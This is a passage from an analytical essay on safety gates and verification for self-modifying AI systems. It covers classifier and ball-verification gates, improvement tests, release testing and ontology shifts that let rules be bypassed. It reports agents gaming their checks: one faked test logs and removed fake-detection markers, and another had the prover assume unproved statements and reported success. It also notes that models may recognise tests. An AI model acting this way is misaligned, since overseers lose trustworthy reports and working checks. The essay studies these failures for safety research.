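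The first three rules hold however poor the planner's judgement becomes, so the gate can enforce them without testing the planner's competence. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends such safeguards for self-modifying systems, including isolation, minimal permissions and access that expires. It adds that an agent must not gain the authority to use a new capability just by creating it. It suggests physical or spending limits for actions with serious consequences, because restoring an earlier version reverses only some of the effects. Reinstalling the old planner, for example, won't take back a letter that one of the firm's clients has already read.

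A separate mechanism can still fail because the planner improves. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview's skill in software engineering and cybersecurity also makes it better at working around restrictions. After a large upgrade to the planner, the firm should therefore have someone attack the filter again, preferably with the new planner's help.

Mechanisms are too crude to replace all of the firm's judgement-based rules. A filter that blocks every client's name also blocks letters to the clients themselves. A better filter could look up who may receive which names, but it could not detect that a true and properly addressed sentence would ruin a client's case. Only the planner can catch that, so the firm has to measure the planner's miss rate again after every upgrade.

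## How far do safety checks on self-modifying AI systems reach today?

Each time the law firm tests a new planner, an unsafe one may pass by luck, and this risk adds up over many upgrades. Scrivens worked out how often the test must reject safe planners to keep the total risk small.

In this model, a self-modification is a change to the system's weights. At step $n$, the gate accepts an unsafe proposal with probability $\delta_n$ and a safe one with probability $\text{TPR}_n$, the true positive rate. Scrivens's two conditions from earlier, a finite total risk and no limit on accepted changes, then become

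$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \delta_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \text{TPR}_n = \infty$$

The first condition leaves a positive chance that no unsafe change is ever accepted. Scrivens calls the accepted changes improvements, but the second sum counts every safe change that is accepted, even if it makes the system worse at its job. So neither condition requires measuring improvement.

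### What a classifier can accept

A classifier gate looks at some features of a proposal, such as its scores on a few tests, and judges from them whether the proposal is safe. Scrivens assumes that safe and unsafe proposals overlap, so that an unsafe proposal could show any features that a safe one could. Then

$$\text{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}$$

for exponents $\beta$ below 1, each with a constant $C$ that depends on how well the features separate the two groups. The proof writes the true positive rate as an integral, over the accepted region, of the ratio between the safe and unsafe probabilities. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, then splits off the factor $\delta_n^{\beta}$.

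A classifier that never accepts an unsafe proposal therefore never accepts a safe one either. If $\delta_n$ falls like $1/n^p$ for some $p$ above 1, the true positive rates add up to at most a constant times the sum of $1/n^{p\beta}$. Scrivens's assumptions allow a $\beta$ large enough to make this sum finite, so the second condition fails. Scrivens concedes that a classifier might still meet both conditions if $\delta_n$ falls more slowly, for instance like $1/(n \ln^2 n)$.

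A second theorem, about a finite number of steps $N$, has no such exception. Suppose the features follow bell curves whose averages are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart. The true positive rates of the best possible classifier then add up to

$$U^*(N,B) = N \cdot \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N) + \Delta\big)$$

Here $B$ is the risk budget, the sum of all the $\delta_n$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a million steps, $B = 1$ and $\Delta = 1$, each $\delta_n$ has to be about one in a million. A classifier this strict accepts only 0.0087% of safe proposals, or about 87 if all million are safe. Scrivens compares these 87 with 500,000 for a gate that proves safety, but gets that figure simply by assuming that such a gate accepts half of the safe proposals and none of the unsafe ones.

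The comparison depends heavily on $\Delta$, so it is weaker evidence against testing than it seems. With $\Delta = 4$, the same formula gives about 225,000. The firm can also raise $\Delta$ by running more tests. If each test separates safe from unsafe planners by one standard deviation and the tests are independent, 23 tests together separate the two groups by $\sqrt{23} \approx 4.8$ standard deviations. The classifier can then accept half of the safe proposals too.

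Real features may be much less informative. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, measured separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 in three simulated control tasks. With separations that small, the firm would need roughly 2,700 to 6,500 independent tests for each proposal. Scrivens also tried eighteen classifiers on a 240-weight network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. One accepted 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones. Another, which Scrivens retrained during the experiment, rejected every change after step 42.

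### A ball around verified weights

Scrivens's alternative starts from weights $\theta_0$ that somebody has already verified. In the robot example, $\theta_0$ avoids every obstacle on a fixed list of routes, and $m$ is the closest it ever comes to one. $L$ is a Lipschitz constant: moving the weights by a distance $d$ shifts the robot's path by at most $Ld$. The gate accepts new weights $\theta$ if and only if

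$$\|\theta - \theta_0\| < r = \frac{m}{L}$$

The new path then differs from the old one by less than $L \cdot m/L = m$, so the robot can't reach an obstacle on those routes. The gate only has to measure a distance, which takes 0.01 milliseconds, while simulating the routes takes 410 milliseconds.

This is a sufficient condition for safety, like the fixed filter on the law firm's outgoing mail. It doesn't depend on how well the robot drives, so it needs no measure of improvement, and a clumsier controller passes if it is close enough to $\theta_0$. The system can still search the ball for better controllers by ordinary optimisation, which raised performance by about 3% in one of Scrivens's tests.

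The result about classifiers relies on the overlap assumption, which fails when the feature is distance from $\theta_0$, because no unsafe proposal is closer than $r$ to $\theta_0$. A classifier that used this distance would be the ball verifier. The two gates differ in what their designers know, because the ball verifier relies on a region that somebody has shown to contain nothing unsafe.

The values of $L$ that Scrivens could prove give much smaller radii than values estimated from samples. For a network of 240 weights, the radius is 0.0021 with the proven value and 0.0262 with the estimate. For 17,408 weights, the radii are 0.00003 and 0.0238.

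These balls are also small compared with the changes in the classifier tests. In the main run with the robot, the radius was 0.0073, while a typical proposal in the classifier tests moved the weights by about 0.155. The verifier would have rejected nearly all of those proposals. Scrivens instead gave it proposals thirty times smaller, and it accepted all 500. Since all 500 were inside the ball, none was unsafe, and a gate that accepted everything would have done just as well.

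Scrivens also tried the verifier on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, fine-tuned by training only 147,456 additional numbers. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its fine-tuned value. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, and 8 of 100 outside it were unsafe.

This is weak evidence for a safety gate. Perplexity measures competence, and a model can have low perplexity and still leak client files. Even by this standard, 50 successes out of 50 show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of random changes inside the ball are unsafe. That bound may not hold for a system that optimises itself, because it doesn't choose its changes at random.

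Scrivens also never tested the radius that the formula gives. Scrivens estimated $L$ as 0.168 from 100 random probes, with a safety factor of five. The margin $m$ was 16.31, so the radius $m/L$ is about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the starting weight vector. The eight unsafe changes were all more than 1.5 capped radii away. If any of them was closer than 97, the estimate of $L$ was too low. Scrivens does derive a provable bound for language models, but it allows only about 3.5 fine-tuning steps in a model of GPT-2's size.

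The system stays within $r$ of its starting point no matter how many changes the gate accepts, so even 500,000 accepted changes might add up to very little. Scrivens addresses this with ball chaining, which verifies the current weights afresh and then draws a new ball around them. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, 42 such moves covered 234 times the radius of a single ball without a detected violation. Scrivens says this validates the mechanism but not the safety test. A stricter test with 50 prompts caught 20 violations that the simpler one missed.

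Each move requires a full verification. Engineers have managed that for small neural networks for aircraft, but nobody can yet do it even once for a large language model. And if the law firm's new planner is a different program, its distance from the old one is undefined, so the ball suits gradual training much better than replacement.

### Gates that test for improvement

Most working systems select for performance instead. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, describe a Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces Schmidhuber's proof of improvement with a statistical test. It trains the old and new versions from the same $n$ random starting points and records the difference in performance each time. In the simplest version of the test, the gate accepts the new version only if

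$$\hat\mu - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_t)}{2n}} > 0$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the average difference, every difference lies between $a$ and $b$, and $\delta_t$ is the error the gate allows in round $t$. The $\delta_t$ values add up to a fixed total, which limits the chance of ever accepting a harmful change.

In ten rounds of changes to an image classifier's training, the gate accepted one change, which raised accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56%. On a larger set of images, one change looked 2.9 percentage points better in short trials, but every apparent gain disappeared in longer trials, and the gate accepted no changes.

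Wu and colleagues call this a safety layer, but they define a "harmful" change as one that lowers true performance. A planner that leaked more files and also wrote better letters could pass. The statistics would work just as well for safety if the firm counted leaks instead of good letters, and it could keep the same error budget.

The agent in Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* rewrites its own code, and the system scores each new version on programming benchmarks before adding it to an archive. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the score rose from 20% to 50%. Some ancestors of the best agent had performed worse than their own parents. Requiring improvement at every step would have excluded them, but a safety check alone would not have rejected them for lower scores. This is a practical argument for requiring only safety, since a version that performs worse may lead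 to a better one later.

But the agent also wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests, when the agent had never run them. Because the log stayed in its context, it later treated those changes as tested. The researchers then rewarded it for not faking its use of tools, and put markers in the system to detect fakes. In some cases, the agent removed the markers, despite instructions not to, and got a perfect score. The researchers noticed because they had kept a record of every change. They had also run the experiments in isolated environments under human supervision. The detection failed because it depended on code that the agent could edit, so the induction over versions had no sound gate.

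### A better procedure with two accidents

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) tests performance and safety separately. In this system, a language model with fixed weights moves a simulated robot arm by following a text of rules and facts. Another model call, the proposer, rewrites this text after studying failed attempts. A gate keeps a rewrite only if the arm succeeds in at least three more validation episodes and the number of unsafe episodes, in which the arm touches the table, does not increase. Every fact about the robot's body must cite a measurement from one of its tools.

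The system also changed its own improvement procedure by rewriting the instructions that the proposer follows. Before comparing the old and new procedures, Yang and Xu decided that the new one would have to do better on two sets of unfamiliar tasks, with no more unsafe episodes than the old one. They ran each procedure three times from the same starting text.

| Result over three runs | Old procedure | New procedure |
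|---|---|---|
| Successes on the first set (of 297) | 166 | 229 |
| Successes on the second set (of 297) | 138 | 214 |
| Unsafe episodes (of 594) | 0 | 2 |

The new procedure met the performance criterion but failed the safety one, so Yang and Xu don't claim safe recursive improvement. Both results are uncertain. With three runs per procedure, the difference in performance could be chance ($p = 0.15$ on the first set and 0.10 on the second). Both accidents happened in a single run, and even two independent accidents would both happen under the new procedure a quarter of the time if the two procedures were equally dangerous. The arm also ran out of model requests more often under the old procedure, so it grasped fewer objects and had fewer chances to touch the table.

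Across all the experiments, seven episodes on unfamiliar tasks were unsafe. All seven used improved texts, and in each one the same part of the right finger touched the table. That part sits 12 mm below the fingertip, but the tools report only the tip's position. In six of the seven episodes, the model had lowered the tip to 12 mm above the table. The gate would have rejected a true statement about how low the finger reaches, because every fact had to cite a tool result.

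Yang and Xu conclude that the software controlling the arm's motion should block such moves, whatever the text contains. This matters more for a real robot because, as Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, restoring the old software doesn't repair a damaged object. They also found no study of physical AI that isolated a gain from recursion itself.

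### What cheaper proofs change

A limit on the arm's motion is ordinary code, and AI systems can now write such code together with proofs about it. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave a general coding agent 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a framework for verifying programs that run in parallel. One such lemma can take an expert days to prove. The agent proved all of them without expert help, as well as 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. Earlier automatic provers had proved 12% to 48% of easier collections. The agent could try each lemma up to thirty times, and a small trusted kernel checked every attempt, so the only harm from a wrong proof was lost time.

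Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write both security software and proofs about it. The prover confirmed 49,280 statements about the code. For one encryption scheme, a person supervised the agents for about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand, but calls this single comparison illustrative. For most of the software, the proofs show only that it doesn't crash or misuse memory, not that it computes the right results.

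For a self-modifying system, the main benefit is that a proposer can attach proofs to its upgrades with little effort. A gate that accepts only proved changes will then reject fewer safe ones for lack of time to prove them. The law firm could also verify its filter, its permission system and the gate itself. Kumar's estimate of four person-years for a self-improving Botworld agent would probably be much lower today. But all these proofs concern conventional programs. None shows how a language model's weights will behave, so easier proof helps little with rules that depend on the planner's judgement.

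A proof also doesn't help if the specification is wrong or incomplete. In Philipp's project, an agent had to compute encryption keys by combining several values in a fixed order, and it swapped two of them. Every proof still passed because nobody had specified the order, and even the opening exchange with another program worked. The mistake showed only when OpenSSH, an independent implementation, failed to exchange the first encrypted packet with the agent's implementation.

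Agents may also tamper with what they have to prove. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some statements, it set the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent left parts of the code out of the proof instead. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports a similar tendency to weaken statements or add unsound assumptions.

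Kan and colleagues prevented such tricks by blocking any edit that added an axiom or changed a lemma, which was possible because people had already written the lemmas. The firm's gate needs the same protection, so someone other than the agent has to write the safety invariant S and keep it where the agent can't edit it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes verified software that AI agents built without human code review, concludes that human attention now belongs on the specifications.

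### Release tests in place of proof

AI companies can't prove that their largest models are safe, so they test them before release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September after researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, named two evaluations in which the model did worse than its predecessor, one on staying within the scope of what users had authorised and one on reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

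OpenAI rejected a next-generation model because of its safety results, and gains in other abilities didn't make up for them. People built the model and made the decision, so this isn't a case of self-modification. But the decision followed the logic of the weaker demand, which is to verify that a system stays safe without verifying that it reasons better. The safety results came from tests and provide little evidence about situations the tests didn't cover.

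Passing safety tests is even weaker evidence of safety if a model can tell a test from real use. Some recent models have written during safety tests that they might be in a test, though this doesn't show that they behaved differently as a result. But if the law firm's planner behaved well only when it suspected a test, all 23 of the firm's tests would miss that flaw, and so would 6,500. The filter on outgoing mail doesn't have this weakness, because it blocks a client's name whether or not the planner suspects a test.

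## What happens to a safety rule when the upgraded system no longer uses its concepts?

The law firm's filter can recognise a client's name because a name is a string of letters, however the planner represents it. Many other rules depend on words such as "file", "harm" or "delete", and a gate can check those rules only if the words still refer to something in the successor. An upgrade can change a system's ontology, the set of objects, states and relations it uses to model the world. If old terms then have no clear counterpart, the system has gone through an ontology shift.

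One of the two standard examples comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't fundamental and may not appear at all. The designers wrote the goal as a function of states in the old model, so it isn't defined for states in the new one.

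The other example, from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, is an AI that has to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and its world model represents every carbon atom as a basic object with the code 6. The goal is then easy to write as a count of the 6-objects bonded to exactly four other 6-objects. Once the AI learns that atoms have parts, its best model of the world may contain no 6-objects. A person using common sense would conclude that carbon atoms had always consisted of electrons and a nucleus with six protons, but the entry gives no formula that would make an AI conclude this.

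A more efficient representation is more likely to cause such a shift than new physics is. According to Arbital, an AI would probably find one for diamonds long before it discovered anything new about what they are made of. The firm's planner could likewise change how it stores documents without learning anything new about the law.

### Lost terms, split terms and bypassed rules

A term can stop referring to anything, as "atom" does in de Blanc's example. If a safety rule depends on the term, a rigorous gate will detect this because the proof contains a symbol that nothing in the successor defines.

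A term can also turn out to have several possible meanings that were equivalent in the old model. The diamond AI's old model treated all carbon atoms as alike, but its new one includes carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but weighs more, and the physical facts don't determine whether a diamond made of it counts as diamond. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Even if the facts about its brain are clear, people still have to decide what they value.

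For the law firm, "client file" could split in the same way. The old planner kept only the text of each document, but a new one might also keep a summary and whatever it has learned from reading the document. A rule that client files must stay on the firm's own computers could then be read in at least three ways, and somebody has to choose one. The AI could ask its programmers, but Arbital points out that "programmer" is also a term from the old ontology, so the AI might not know whom to ask. A gate outside the system avoids that problem because it doesn't rely on the planner to identify the firm's partners.

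Finally, the successor can bypass the rule. Every term keeps its old meaning, but the successor has new ways of acting that the rule's categories don't cover, so it satisfies the rule even though the rule no longer protects anything.

Bypassing is the worst of these failures for verification because the proof still succeeds, whereas a lost term stops the proof and a split term at least gives a reviewer something to query. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) reproduces a table in which Stuart Armstrong rated the dangers of an ontological crisis. Armstrong saw no danger from an AI that finds the world incomprehensible, and the greatest danger from one whose goals have picked up a lot of noise, because people would struggle to detect the change. His ratings are judgements about goals, not measurements, but the same reasoning about detection applies to safety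 rules.

### A rule against deleting files

Suppose the old agent stores each document as a file on a disk, with backups in case the disk fails. The only way to lose a document is to call an operation named "delete". The firm therefore adopts this rule:

$$\forall x\, \forall t:\ \text{File}(x) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{Delete}(x,t)$$

The safety rule is that no file $x$ is deleted at any time $t$. This is a good rule for the old agent, because proving that nothing is ever deleted also proves that nothing is ever lost.

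The successor instead stores documents by training one neural network on each in turn, and it regenerates the text when somebody asks for it. This takes far less space, but training on a new document changes the weights that hold the old ones. After a few thousand new documents, nobody can recover a contract from last year.

The successor's code has no operation called "delete", so the gate proves the rule even more easily than before. For the old agent, the verifier had to show that no path through the program reached the delete operation. If the network's contents don't count as files, the rule is also trivially true, because any statement about all files is true when there are none.

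The induction over versions correctly carried "no deletion" from each version to the next, but the firm cared about "no loss". In the old storage system, documents could be lost only through deletion, but nobody had included this fact in the safety invariant S. The firm could add it, so that the gate must prove that it holds for every successor. The network would then correctly fail. But the proof would need a definition of "lost" that applies to a network's weights, which is the kind of definition the firm already lacked.

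A better rule would require the agent to return any stored document, word for word, within a minute of a request. It refers only to the system's inputs and outputs, so it applies to both disks and networks. Even this rule can become inadequate if a later successor returns every draft of a contract perfectly but keeps no record of which draft the client signed. On the old disk, that information was part of the file, so nobody thought to include it in the rule.

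This differs from an ordinary loophole, such as hiding client data in file names, which a careful tester could have found before the first upgrade. No test of the old agent would have revealed documents fading from a network, because the old agent had no such network.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes a related failure in today's agents, where every step of a task complies with policy but the whole sequence violates it. Its remedy is to check the full sequence instead of individual steps. This would catch an agent that splits a forbidden transfer into several permitted ones. It would not catch the failure in the firm's network, because the network's full history contains no deletion either.

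### Goals may stop an agent, but prohibitions may free it

An agent tends to stall when its goal becomes undefined, but to keep working when a prohibition does. Suppose the goal requires a diamond to exist. If "diamond" refers to nothing, the goal is unmet whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. De Blanc says that an agent has to resolve this crisis before it can plan towards its goals, and until then it may stop. A prohibition requires that something never happen. If "file" refers to nothing, the agent can't break the rule about files, so it continues its other work with one fewer restriction.

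Stopping isn't guaranteed, though. Suppose the diamond AI gives a small probability $p$ to living in a world where carbon atoms are basic objects, and its goal assigns the same value $c$ to everything that could happen in any other world. The expected value of an action $a$ is then

$$p\,D(a) + (1-p)\,c$$

where $D(a)$ is the amount of diamond that the action would produce if carbon were basic. The second term is the same for every action, so the AI chooses by $D(a)$ alone, even if $p$ is one in a billion. Arbital describes an AI that can't even consider other kinds of world. It would explain the evidence for quantum physics by supposing that a giant computer made of classical atoms was simulating it, and would try to make diamonds in the world outside the computer. It isn't clear what the AI would actually do in that case, but it would do something.

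The usual remedy for prohibitions is to deny by default, so that the gate or permission system allows only what it can positively classify as harmless. Current agents seem to do the reverse. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested models on requests that broke an organisation's policy, where the facts that made them violations were missing from the model's context. The models violated the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. They lacked facts rather than concepts, but the result suggests what an agent does when a rule depends on information it can't detect. Without those facts, the models also couldn't reliably tell risky requests from safe ones, so an agent that refused whenever it was unsure would have blocked a lot of legitimate work.

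Denying by default blocks more improvements as upgrades get more ambitious. A gate that rejects whatever the old vocabulary doesn't cover will reject the network that loses contracts, and also a search tool that finds useful precedents using a kind of similarity lawyers have no word for. It will mostly admit upgrades that do familiar things faster. The firm can recover some of the blocked improvements by having people study the rejected upgrades and extend the vocabulary, but this takes time and only works if they can understand the new concepts.

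Denying by default also doesn't stop every bypass. The network loses old contracts as it learns new documents, and the firm may well have listed "learn from a new document" as a permitted operation. The gate refuses only operations that look unfamiliar, so it would then allow the updates that cause the loss.

### Do AI systems form concepts that people lack?

How often a safety rule's concepts will fit an upgraded system poorly depends partly on whether AI systems form concepts that people don't have. The best evidence that they do comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human player by playing against itself.

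They represented a concept as a vector $v$ in the network's internal activations. AlphaZero considers many possible continuations from a position before it chooses one. The researchers looked for the simplest vector that fits the chosen continuation at least as well as an inferior one at every step:

$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

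Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activation at step $t$ of the chosen continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is the activation at the same step of the inferior one. The inequality reverses for concepts that a plan avoids. To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

The candidate concepts then went through two filters. The first removed the 97.6% that an earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples and apply to new positions. The second kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games. It removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

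Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
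| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Performance improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because there were only four players and the puzzles varied in difficulty. Studying the solutions may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general, and there was no comparison group to rule this out.

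In one of the positions, most players would use a rook to attack the enemy king. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. Each manoeuvre is familiar, but using them there goes against what strong players learn. So a "new concept" may often be a new combination of old ones, which a long enough description could capture. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* also found that many human chess concepts can be recovered from the network, although AlphaZero was trained without human games.

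The grandmasters' success suggests that people may be able to extend a gate's vocabulary. However, the first filter kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, so the experiment can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people would fail to learn. The rules of chess also still applied whatever concepts AlphaZero used, because they refer to moves on the board, not the reasons for them.

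The evidence from language models is thinner. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words for machine concepts, but they assume that such concepts differ from ours. They reject the idea that larger models will converge on human concepts, because superhuman systems will know things that people don't. They answer the objection that ordinary language can already describe any concept by arguing that a long description is too clumsy to combine with other words. That clumsiness matters less for a gate, which can use a definition several pages long.

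They also trained a new word to capture Gemma's own standard for a good response, leaving the rest of Google's model unchanged. When they asked for answers that were "extremely good" in this sense, Gemma gave them an average score of 3.8, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. This small difference shows that a model's standard can be given a name, but not that the standard is alien.

In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma a new word that made it answer in a single sentence. When they asked it for synonyms, Gemma suggested "lack", among others. They then asked the ordinary model for "a lack answer", and the average length of its replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened replies from Gemini, a different Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

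This result is a warning to anyone who writes safety rules in English for a model to interpret, since two models responded to a common word in a way that its human readers would never have guessed. It isn't evidence of alien concepts, because brevity is an ordinary one. The same experiments give some reason for optimism. When Gemma's own longer descriptions replaced its new words, they produced on average 83% of the intended change in behaviour, compared with 92% for the new words. However, people had chosen all seven concepts in that comparison, so English was always likely to have words for them.

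In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim, that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Part of their argument is that a network with $N$ possible internal states has $2^N$ possible properties, far more than anyone could describe briefly. But they acknowledge that nearly all of these properties are arbitrary sets of states that the network never uses, so we can infer little about real models from the count.

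Pierucci and colleagues make a more persuasive point about method. Researchers usually choose a familiar concept, such as deception, and search for it inside a model, which could make models look more human than they are. Pierucci and colleagues propose searching instead for internal patterns that researchers can locate reliably and that change the model's behaviour, but that no verbal description accurately captures. They say it is an open question whether trained models contain any such patterns. Even if researchers found one, a rule that identified it by its coordinates in the network might no longer work after the next round of training.

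It's unclear how often upgrades will introduce concepts that people can't grasp, but a successor can bypass a rule without them. The firm's partners could understand in five minutes the network that loses contracts, if someone thought to explain it to them.

### Does every fixed rule go out of date?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that any fixed specification of human values will stop fitting the world, partly because AI systems change the world they operate in. Suppose designers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. It later learns to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. Transparency has now split into clarity and faithfulness, which the original rule doesn't distinguish. Consent may split too, because users whose trust an assistant has cultivated may explicitly approve things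 they would otherwise have refused.

Spizzirri combines this with two older philosophical problems: facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose, and some values may have no common scale. A specification falls into the trap when it stops responding to the process it governs. Spizzirri argues that regular updates don't solve the problem, because each one "replaces one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". Spizzirri wants a system that can revise, through continuing contact with people, the concepts it uses to understand values.

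This would undermine the induction over versions, which needs a fixed S. If the system can help revise S, S may drift towards permitting whatever the system was going to do anyway. Spizzirri accepts that values formed this way might diverge from human values or be manipulated, and that checking them would be at least as hard as checking a fixed specification.

A more cautious option is for people to revise S between upgrades. The old proofs established only the old S, so the firm has to prove the new S for the version now in use and restart the induction from there. If that version fails, the firm has to repair it or go back to one that passes. This takes a lot of work, but people still decide every change to the rule. Spizzirri would count this approach as another series of snapshots, but also says that fixed specifications are often adequate for systems with a limited task and outside monitoring.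 That description fits the law firm's agent fairly well.

The argument is also stronger for a rule like "be transparent" than for one like "no outgoing message contains a client's name", which leaves much less room for a concept to split. The examples of transparency and consent are imagined, so they show how a concept could split but not how often this happens.

The main reply is that most old concepts survive as approximations. Physicists no longer treat atoms as fundamental, but thermostats still work and jewellers still know what a diamond is. Pärnpuu uses bridge laws, which connect a term in one theory to a term in another, to explain how easy cases such as heat and the chemical bond carry over to a more detailed physics. Pain is harder, because different physical states may produce it in different animals, and some pairs of theories may have no common measure. A commenter on Arbital's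 entry adds that the process that first taught an AI a concept could teach it the same concept again under new physics. On this view, the crisis arises mainly for designers who write a goal directly in terms of atoms, which nobody should do anyway.

This reply is convincing for lost terms, and for split terms when the candidates rarely give different results in practice. If carbon-14 makes up a tiny part of all carbon, it hardly matters whether the diamond AI counts it. But an AI that searches hard for unusual options could make the rare cases common, so an approximation that was good enough for the old planner may not be for the new one.

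The reply doesn't address bypassed rules. After the firm's agent moves its documents into a network, "delete" has the same precise meaning as before, but documents can now be lost without the agent ever deleting them. To protect the contracts, someone has to understand each new version's storage well enough to work out how it could lose a document.

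## Can the old rule be translated into the new concepts?

The firm could try to reuse its old rule instead of working out from scratch how each new version could lose a document. To do this, it needs a translation map, a function that takes each state of the new model and returns the corresponding state of the old model. The gate then applies the old rule to that state.

### A corridor with an extra square

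De Blanc proposed a way to compute such a map for models with a finite number of states. In these models, the agent's action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and each state determines the probabilities of what the agent's sensors show. The map $\varphi$ gives the probability $\varphi_{ij}$ that new state $j$ corresponds to old state $i$. The old utility function $U_0$ then gives every new state a value:

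$$U_1(j) = \sum_i \varphi_{ij}\, U_0(i)$$

To choose $\varphi$, de Blanc requires that each model can simulate the other. Take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. The translation back uses a second map, called $\varphi^{-1}$ although it may not be a true inverse. Let $T^x$ be a model's table of transition probabilities for action $x$, and $A$ its table of sensor probabilities, with subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new. The best pair of maps minimises

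$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \varphi^{-1} T_0^x \varphi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi\, T_1^x \varphi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\varphi^{-1})$$

where $D$ measures how badly the second set of probabilities approximates the first. The names of the states play no part, so the method works even if the two models have no vocabulary in common.

De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. The best result of ten runs was this:

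| New square | Old square 1 | Old square 2 | Old square 3 | Old square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The goal translates cleanly into the new concepts. New square 5 has a utility of 1 and every other square has 0, so the agent walks to the right end, as most people would expect.

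De Blanc discusses only goals, but one can also apply his table to a prohibition. Suppose the old rule was "never stand on square 3". New square 4 corresponds to old square 3 with a weight of 1, and new square 3 with a weight of 0.496. A strict reading forbids any new square that may correspond to old square 3, which rules out both. A lenient reading forbids only those that probably do, which rules out just new square 4.

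The lenient reading permits new square 3 by a margin of 0.004. If the old rule had forbidden old square 2 instead, the same reading would have forbidden new square 3, because its weight for old square 2 is 0.503. But the corridor looks the same from both ends, so the difference between these weights is an artifact of the search.

The ends translate well because the sensors distinguish them. The squares in between all look the same, and counting steps from the ends doesn't fully match old squares to new ones, because new square 3 is two steps from each end and no old square was. If the designers made the rule because of a trapdoor next to the right end, it should now cover new square 4. If the trapdoor was two steps from the left end, the rule should cover new square 3, and the lenient reading lets the agent fall through. Both descriptions picked out the same square in the old corridor, so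 nobody had to say which one they meant. Somebody now has to choose, and neither model contains the reason for the rule.

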